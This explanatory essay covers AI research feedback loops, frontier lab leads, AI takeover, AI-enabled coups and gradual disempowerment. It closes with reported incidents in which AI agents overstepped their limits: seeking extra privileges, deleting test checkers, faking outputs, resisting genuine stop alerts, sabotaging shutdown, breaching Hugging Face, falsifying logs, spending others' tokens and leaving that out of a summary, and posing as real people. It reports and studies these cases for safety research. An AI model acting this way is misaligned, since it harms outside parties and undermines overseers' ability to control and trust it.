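Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first version of Claude Code. Studies at the time had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The fourfold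 estimate is very likely too high, so the true increase per point is probably even smaller.

In the gap model, 9% per point corresponds to an αβ of about 0.6. If two laboratories worked in isolation with equal computing power, and one had twice the other's algorithmic efficiency, its lead would shrink to less than 1.2:1 after three rounds of this loop.

### How secure is that estimate?

The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the first 8 of the 16 points made researchers only 20% more productive and the last 8 accounted for the rest of the fourfold increase, the recent rate would be about 15% per point, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

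The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The paper uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year, but it also lists others. Repeating the calculation with those estimates, while still assuming that research effort triples every year, gives very different thresholds.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
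|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise every threshold in the table. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is therefore a reasonable best guess, but an uncertain one.

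Most of the evidence that AI speeds up research comes from the companies selling it. Besides the survey, Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and the study of pull requests found that engineers can produce more code than their colleagues can review. In a more relevant test, Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

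In a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. But the workers were judging their own productivity, and laboratories may get more out of AI than other employers.

A loop that starts to accelerate may not keep accelerating for long. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, since AI seems likely to help most where researchers can check an improvement quickly. A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers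 might also have too few chips to test their ideas. A system that becomes very good at making AI training more efficient might not become equally good at running a company or a clinical trial, so its owner could lead in research without earning much from it.

### Does anyone stay ahead?

No company has pulled away from the rest since 2024, which suggests that the three loops together have not been strong enough to widen a lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times, and a typical model kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 kept it longest, for just over three months.

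This is good evidence against a runaway lead so far, but some of the turnover is only weak evidence that one company overtook another. Epoch AI counted models, so a company that replaced its own best model added to the total. Staggered releases also add to the turnover. If two laboratories with equally good research each released a new model every six months, three months apart, they would take turns at the top. And the index can include only models that outsiders can test, while a laboratory may be using a better one internally.

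The companies near the top have a much more stable lead as a group. Epoch AI found that American developers have made every model at the frontier of the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. New leaders have therefore come from a small set of companies in one country. Increasing returns may be part of the reason, since most companies can't afford to train a competitive model, while those that can remain close enough to overtake one another.

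Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly limit the group's advantage. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average in the first part of 2026, or about 8 points on the index. Its earlier analysis had found a lag of three months and 7 points. A customer who refuses a leading company's terms can therefore often use a free model about as good as the leader's was a few months earlier. In Emerson's terms, that alternative makes the customer less dependent on the leaders.

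The average lag may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost half. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. A few months could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, since an attacker with a better system may find weaknesses that defenders have not yet fixed. Open models also cost money to run. Vincent and colleagues point out that people may need capital to use or profit from them, so the main beneficiaries could be other large companies.

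Whether one company holds the lead or several share it matters a lot to customers. A company with a system that nobody else can match can raise its prices or choose whom to serve, but if five companies have similar systems, each has to offer reasonable terms because customers can leave. If all five agreed on terms, though, or a government required the same terms of them all, most customers would have to accept those terms or fall back on an open model, because nobody else would have a comparable system. A shared lead can also give the group political influence that no member would have alone.

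Measuring the lag in months can also hide a growing gap. A laboratory four months behind the leader needs about 1.4 times as much computing power to match its results if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and about 2.2 times as much if efficiency rises tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a self-sustaining acceleration, small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in capability and power. The frequent changes of leader since 2024 took place while the research loop was probably too weak to sustain itself. If the loop became stronger, a laboratory that reached the self-sustaining threshold seven weeks before its rivals might build a lead that is very hard to close.

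## Who ends up with the power: the system, its owners or no one?

If one laboratory built a lead that nobody could close, its directors might hold the resulting power, or they might lose control of the systems that gave them the lead. Writers on AI risk have described both possibilities, as a coup by a small group that uses AI and as a takeover by AI systems. They have also described a third, *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any person or system seizing power.

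### When AI systems take over

Carlsmith's premises are about whether capable AI systems would try to seize power. Bales assumes that they would try and would gain a great deal of power, then asks what people would lose. He separates three losses:

- *domination*, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, for instance by forcing them to work;
- *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves, because they lack food, shelter or the company of others;
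- *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its say over how civilisation develops.

People could suffer one of these losses without the others. In one of his examples, AI systems leave humanity most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation of their own. Life on Earth might be pleasant, but people would have no say in most of what happened.

How much people lose depends on the systems' goals. A trading system that has one minute to decide whether to buy a certain share has little use for most of the world's resources. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, would always benefit from more resources, and even slight human interference would set it back. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such unlimited goals.

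Domination also requires abilities within a certain range. A weak system can't control people, while a very strong one may have no use for their labour and no reason to fear them. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and allows that it may not exist. People would still not be safe from a system above this range, because it could take the land and energy they need.

Force must also work better than trade for a system to have reason to use it. A system that attacked people would risk retaliation, probably with the help of AI systems that people still controlled, so it might do better to pay people instead. Bales concludes that the case for expecting radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue power without limit, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power without limit, partly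 because people will act to reduce the risk.

### Coups that need very few people

Nobody can seize a country alone. Anyone who tries needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and most other people to keep going to work. In Emerson's terms, these people have power over a ruler because the ruler depends on them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could end this dependence.

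A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak or lose a document, but a machine built to follow one man's orders would do none of these things. The replacement could happen in public over many years, with each purchase justified by lower costs or fewer casualties.

Someone at an AI company could also train a system to be secretly loyal to them. The system would pass an army's tests and work normally after deployment, until it acted on that loyalty. AI systems that help train their successors might pass the loyalty on. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits such as a liking for owls from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, suggests one way this could happen. But a plan to betray an army under certain conditions is far more complicated than such a preference and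 may not transfer as easily.

The remaining route is exclusive access. A few senior people in a company or government might control AI systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, persuading people, designing weapons and breaking into computers. They would have the equivalent of a large expert staff that reported only to them.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. If a plot needs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance falls to 5%, even though each person is as likely to expose it as before. In practice, people don't decide independently, since one soldier's refusal encourages others, but that gives a plotter another reason to want fewer soldiers.

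A long historical record supports the claim that rulers need cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup has restrained some of the worst abuses. The claim that AI could replace those people is a forecast. Armies would need machines that can do soldiers' work, and companies would need systems that can match their best staff with little supervision.

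An AI system that did exactly what its controller wanted would be less likely to seize power itself, but it would be more useful to a controller who wanted to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate challenge from takeover by the AI itself. It rejects the common view that everything depends on whether developers align their systems.

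### Systems that outsiders don't know about

Exclusive access would be hardest to notice inside an AI company, because the company can use a new system before it tells anyone that the system exists. The argument about undisclosed deployment goes as follows:

1. A company trains a system that is much better than any public one and uses it for its own research.
2. The system helps to produce a better successor, which the company also keeps to itself.
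3. Governments and rivals judge the company by the products it has released, so they underestimate its lead.
4. When they learn the truth, the few people who direct the internal systems already have abilities that nobody outside can match or check.

The second step relies on AI speeding up AI research. The best estimate so far is that this feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. A company that held back its best system would also lose the revenue it needs to buy computing power. A delayed release is not evidence of a plot, because companies also have innocent reasons to delay, such as safety testing or a shortage of chips.

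Employees are another safeguard. When hundreds of researchers work on a company's best system, any of them who objects to how the directors use it can tell a journalist or a regulator. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer employees need to know what the best system can do. Secrecy then becomes easier, as does a coup, because both require fewer people to cooperate.

### Losing influence without a seizure

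Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system seeks power and nobody stages a coup. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but also because these institutions can't work without human labour and thought. They have therefore had to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. If AI can supply the labour and thought more cheaply, people lose that protection.

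In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Firms pay people, who spend the money on things they want, so firms make those things. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI might learn the new tasks too.

Several pressures could push firms to hand work and decisions over to AI systems. A firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers pay taxes on wages and must follow safety rules for staff, but AI systems bring few such costs. People who expect machines to do a job have little reason to spend years learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers makes automation more attractive.

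Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. It grows to 1,000 units, but workers' share falls to 10%, so they receive 100. Ignoring other income, they are two-thirds richer but direct only 10% of all spending, down from 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If land has also become ten times as expensive because data centres compete for it, workers' income will buy only a sixth as much land as it did. People who cannot afford basic necessities in a rich economy have suffered absolute disempowerment.

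The American figures measure how much the economy depends on people now. They can't show that this dependence will change, and the fact that labour's share of income has held up through a century of new machines is, if anything, evidence that it won't. The paper also presents a simplified model, inspired by work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages are not reassuring, but the theory would also be hard to test before the collapse.

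On culture, the paper treats ideas and habits as competing to spread. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that ruined the community that held it usually disappeared with that community. If AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

The closest thing to direct evidence is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations that users posted and newspaper articles about Sydney entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows that a pattern can pass between AI systems through public text. But it did little harm, and people spread it because they found it interesting, so it is a weak example of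 culture that no longer needs people.

States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can ignore many of their demands and use its income to keep the army and the elite loyal. With AI systems in the police and courts, such a government would need fewer officials who might object, and it could detect protests before they grew.

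This argument relies on historical analogy, and the history is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the comparison is more worrying for countries with weak institutions. But oil states still need people to run their ministries and guard their rulers. A state that could automate those jobs would depend on its citizens less than any existing state does, and there is no precedent for how it would behave.

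### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. To repair the damage done by AI, voters could elect a government that taxes AI companies, or consumers could refuse to buy from firms that have dismissed their staff. But influence can also be used to block such repairs. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could likewise spend some of the profits on weakening the rules that slow them down.

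A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can afford to live but depend on the government more than before, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. A government that regulates AI-generated media to protect its voters gains more control over what they see. If voters instead get more direct control over policy, whoever shapes their opinions gains more influence over the law.

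These examples show that each remedy has a drawback, but not that the drawback outweighs the benefit. Pensioners in many democracies live mainly on state payments, and politicians still compete for their votes. But pensioners live among millions of workers whose taxes and labour the state still needs, and who expect to become pensioners themselves. The paper's argument is stronger if several protections weaken at once.

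### Why wouldn't people stop it?

Owning the right assets before a great economic change doesn't guarantee owning the right ones afterwards. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. The writer Beren Millidge uses this example, which Kulveit and colleagues repeat, to question the idea that people who own shares in AI companies could live on the profits while AI advisers move their savings into growing industries.

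The entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that one group of owners can lose out to another, not that humans as a whole can lose out to machines. Ordinary savers often can't buy shares in private companies, but AI systems can't either, so that restriction would mainly help wealthy investors, and power would probably become more concentrated among people. Anyone who lived only on investments would also be more vulnerable. A worker who loses her savings still has her wages, but a person with no prospect of a job would depend entirely on the courts and police to protect her property.

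Davidson, who also writes about coups, criticizes the gradual disempowerment thesis in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI, since human decision-makers can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He also points out that people would have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it with AI's help, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may not become apparent until it is too late. He therefore considers work on those dangers more urgent.

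The best reply to his point about aligned AI is to ask whom each system would serve. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be enough for each system to do what its designers intend. A tax office's system and a company's system could each serve their own institution well while both institutions drifted away from what people want. If a government's systems served the government as an institution, ministers might end up approving proposals they didn't understand, but if the systems served the president personally, he would have something close to a dictator's power.

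Giving every citizen a loyal and brilliant assistant would help, but perhaps not enough. Two countries in an arms race might both have excellent advisers and prefer to stop, yet each could keep building weapons because it couldn't be sure the other had stopped. Better advisers might find a way to verify an agreement, or they might find cleverer ways to cheat. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about which is more likely, and there are no data on this.

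The people in charge may also see the problem and accept it. If handing his decisions to an AI system will make a company director rich for life, he may not care much who runs the company after he dies. If his competitors make the same choice, he could lose his position now by refusing.

The speed of change determines whether people would have time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. If events had moved ten times faster in the twentieth century, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper adds that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the rapid change begins. So even if nobody seized power, it could shift too quickly for a parliament to respond.

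People might also become worse at responding. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, suggests that existing accounts assume a society that can still think and function well enough to act. The essay synthesizes existing work and offers no new data, but it identifies a weak point in Davidson's reply. If AI damaged public debate before it displaced many workers, voters would be less able to agree on what to do about job losses.

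Defenders of the argument sometimes compare future humans with the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Shareholders and ministers might likewise keep their titles while AI systems made the decisions. But English kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The comparison therefore supports the fear of a seizure of power at least as well as the fear of a gradual decline.

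Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself show that people have permanently lost power, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Showing permanent loss requires separate evidence that authority moves to AI, that people lose meaningful influence as a result, and that they have no realistic way to get it back.

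By this standard, most of the evidence concerns the first step. Studies of code review and agents' permissions show people checking less and allowing more, but those people could still change their minds. Power could also become concentrated without causing a catastrophe, since a few companies could hold most of the world's computing capacity under laws that voters could still change.

Kulveit and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction. They also quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who put an additional 50% probability on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. His figure is a personal judgment, and no data on automation so far could support such a precise number.

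### How one outcome turns into another

A leader who used AI to seize power might not keep it. One contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that such a leader would have to trust the AI systems that carried out the coup, and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems had goals of their own, the leader would have made it very easy for them to take power. The contributor therefore expects attempted coups to reduce the chance that nobody takes over by more than they reduce the chance of an AI takeover.

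The plotters would find it hard to check the systems beforehand. They would want few people to know about the plan, but testing a powerful system properly takes many people with different kinds of expertise. They could use other AI systems to do the testing, but those might have the same faults if the same company had trained them in the same way. The plotters would also have to train a system to deceive its legitimate users, and they might be unable to tell whether it was deceiving them too.

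Gradual disempowerment could make a later coup easier. Suppose an elected government automates most of its army over 20 years to save money and lives, and never misuses it. A later president who wants to stay in office after losing an election would then need the help of five people instead of 200. The officials who bought the machines need not have intended this, and some might have refused to help the president.

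Voluntarily handing power to AI systems could also make an AI takeover more likely to succeed, and Bales lists it among the factors that would do so. A system that already runs ports, power stations and payrolls has much less to seize than one that starts with a single server. People who have forgotten how to run those things would also find it harder to shut the system down.

A successful coup could also end in gradual disempowerment. A dictator who relied on AI systems for his intelligence reports, his budget and his security could choose only among the options they gave him. He might not notice that he was losing power, because the systems would still carry out every order he gave. His successors, who had never governed without them, might not know which orders to give.

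## Have AI systems been seen taking more than their task required?

A takeover by AI systems, whether or not people helped start it, would require systems that take more than anyone assigns them. Researchers look for power-seeking by giving agents a job in a test environment and watching whether they try to gain or keep more power than the job needs. Since late 2025, they have also had real incidents to study. In one careful test, models sought power in about 1 in 70 tasks. In the worst incident, about 700 agents helped break into another company's servers.

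### Seven models look after a computer

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven language models in charge of a computer running Linux. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks, such as changing how people log in or stopping a program that was using too much of the processor. It had up to 25 turns for each task and could see its test results as it went. The researchers chose tasks that a model could finish by ordinary means but where extra access might help. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor could also give itself unrestricted control of the machine.

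Seven models each did ten runs of ten tasks under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. None of the instructions asked the model to seek power. One set warned that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, another warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts, a third contained both warnings, and the fourth contained neither.

A language model judged the transcripts and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed about 40, or 1.4% of the total. After this correction, the rate ranged from zero for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five models fell between 0.3% and 1.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for about 22 of the 40 cases, and Azarm and colleagues think confusion explains some of its behaviour. The model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes guessed what they involved and started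 on them unasked. Threatening termination didn't make power-seeking more common. The uncorrected rate was 1% with that warning alone and 2% with neither warning.

The rate could be low because the judge missed cases, so the researchers tested it by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect blatant power-seeking, but it might still miss a more careful agent. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model as the agent in these runs. Human reviewers agreed with every "benign" verdict they sampled, but they did not read all 2,749.

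Most of the models scored higher for *specification gaming*, which means satisfying a test without doing what the test is for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns trying to set up a server, then deleted the script that checked its work. GPT-5 mini could not build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that printed the answers needed to pass the tests. Bondarenko and colleagues had seen similar behavior in 2025, when language models that were losing at chess interfered with the game to force a win.

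Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record because it usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns. It never completed more than 43% of its tasks. Customers want agents that keep trying, so a developer may find it hard to sell the safest model in this test.

### Agents that would not stop

In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the agent a security alert that told it to abandon its work. The alert contained a verification code from the agent's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Opus reasoned that an attacker had stolen the code. GPT-5.2 demanded a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed.

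Neither model gave survival as its reason for refusing. Some suspicion is useful, because an agent that obeyed every supposed emergency alert would be easy to hijack. But these alerts were genuine, and the researchers had no more official way to send one to Claude mid-conversation. Azarm and colleagues counted the refusals separately from power-seeking. If suspicion caused them, a better way to authenticate stop commands might fix the problem, though it wouldn't help with an agent that was trying to keep running.

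An earlier experiment is harder to explain by suspicion. In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. This doesn't establish that o3 valued its own survival. A model that has learned to finish tasks might remove anything that stops it from finishing, including a shutdown mechanism.

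Opus 4.6 showed a milder form of self-preservation. When its pass rate was just below the 70% needed to avoid termination, it often went back to fix tasks it had failed. It described this plan openly, never gave itself extra privileges and always finished its current task first.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to get a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block such work and ran tens of thousands of agents, some for several days. Some of the test's 898 tasks are probably impossible, and according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 have never been solved by any model.

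*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave notes where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

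The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also gained administrator control of part of its infrastructure. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted clues about how the test's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags. They could have got full marks by submitting them, but their instructions allowed only the intended method, and they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, no such grader existed.

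The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, all of them small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

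The independent investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its analysis may have made the agents look better intentioned or better organised than they were, and that they could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them.

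### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behaviour in the models' training. In some training tasks, agents engaged in *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

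Each success of this kind made similar attempts more likely. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that led to the breach. In one of those runs, agents also probed the surrounding systems increasingly often. Their overall rate of unauthorised communication with each other stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

In May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 6 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the system they had been using. This erased their messages, but not whatever the model had learned about leaving them. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the next evening.

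This is good evidence that training can strengthen a habit of taking extra access, and it fits the account of selection among behaviours. The evidence is observational, because nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to see whether the habit disappears. The habit also depends on the setting. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives customers, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. But developers often run their newest models without those protections, especially when testing what the models can do.

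### Mining, borrowed money and false identities

In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computers to earn digital money, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. ROME was in training at the time and tried to use the hardware it was being trained on. This case looks more like the predictions of instrumental convergence than most of the other incidents do, because it involved computing power and money. However, models try out many actions during reinforcement learning, and the attempt doesn't show that ROME had any plan for the money.

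In June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent tokens from someone else's account during a training task. The task was to update a cryptocurrency trading program and install part of it on a test network, where transactions carry a fee in tokens that have no market value. OpenAI had given the model no funds. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the model checked 362 addresses, found an account with enough tokens and used it to pay the fee. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the model's reasoning, which considered whether this was ethical, then concluded that the tokens were worthless and "effectively abandoned". The model's final summary did not mention the account. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, almost three months later.

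The loss was trivial, but spending even a small amount requires the owner's permission. The omission may matter more than the spending, because people who supervise many agents often read only the summaries.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had targeted real people during an exercise in which they were supposed to attack a simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. Nobody approved it. In the most serious case, Anadolu reports, Mythos 5 used accounts that imitated real people to gain access to a service, then tried to conceal what it had done. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. OpenAI points out that the institute had given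 the agents internet access to download tools without explicitly telling them what else they could use it for, which may explain why they went online but hardly explains why they lied about who they were.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from the machine it was meant to attack. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the model tried to abort the task, but a mistake in Anthropic's test software stopped it from doing so. The model then broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected more passwords and changed settings until its computing budget ran out. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model stopped once it recognised that it was on the real internet.

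Companies have since disclosed more cases. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia and taken data from a state website without paying for it. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

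### Did the gains last and grow?

In few of these incidents did agents both keep what they gained and use it to gain more, as accumulating power requires.

| Incident | Gained | Kept | Used to gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Some computing time, at most | No evidence | No evidence, though mined money could buy more computing |
| Hugging Face | Credentials, data, code, control of servers | About two and a half days | Yes |
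| Test-network tokens | The fee for one task | No, the agent spent it | No |
| UK tests | Access to a service through fake accounts | No evidence | The agents tried, but nobody approved their code |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of an outside machine | Until its budget ran out | Yes, within a single run |

Only the Hugging Face agents built up power as a group. Each set of credentials gave them access to systems where they found more credentials, and each success brought more agents into the attack. The share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

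The agent that had started the message board was running out of budget, so it sent its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then coordinated hundreds of agents, which passed some of the work on to other agents.

People took back what the agents had gained, but OpenAI, the agents' developer, didn't know about this growth until after it had ended. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach a day later.

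### How can the test rates be so low?

A rate of 1.4% can be consistent with a breach by 700 agents. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in 1 run in 10,000. A test with 2,800 runs has a 24% chance of including at least one such case, while a company that does 30,000 runs has a 95% chance. If the agents can communicate, one case may be enough to lead to a breach by many, because the others can copy it.

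Hard tasks and long runs also raise the rate. In the SysAdmin test, models sought power in 1.0% of tasks that took them five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. The pattern held when Azarm and colleagues accounted for differences between tasks, although Gemini's confusion may explain part of it. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym (198 tasks) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

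The SysAdmin test also used different models. Even the newest, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are less capable than the models behind most of the incidents of mid-2026, and a model that can't break into a server won't be seen doing it even if it is inclined to.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The judge in the SysAdmin test assigned each act to a single category, so an agent that changed the machine to cheat got a score for specification gaming but none for power-seeking. When GPT-5.2 could not make a website return the page a test expected, it built a copy of the site on its own machine, pointed the test at the copy, and scored zero for power-seeking. Under the same rule, an agent that broke into another company's systems to pass a test might also score zero.

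Incident counts don't show how often agents fail. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. But people were also using more agents and paying more attention to their failures. Without knowing how many runs went well, nobody can tell whether a typical agent had become more dangerous.

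### Narrow task pursuit or early power-seeking?

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" when an AI system carries out a request in a way its user never intended. In his example, an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. It presumably did this to complete the task, not to gain control of the gym.

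Much of the Hugging Face evidence fits this reading. The agent that coordinated the earlier projects hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack once others found no connection. When some of the remaining agents found that their credentials no longer worked, they waited or told the others that this route was closed. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its impossible task before it attacked anyone. Anthropic considers its own incidents serious, and more severe than the behaviour it had reported before, but does not think they are a new kind of misalignment.

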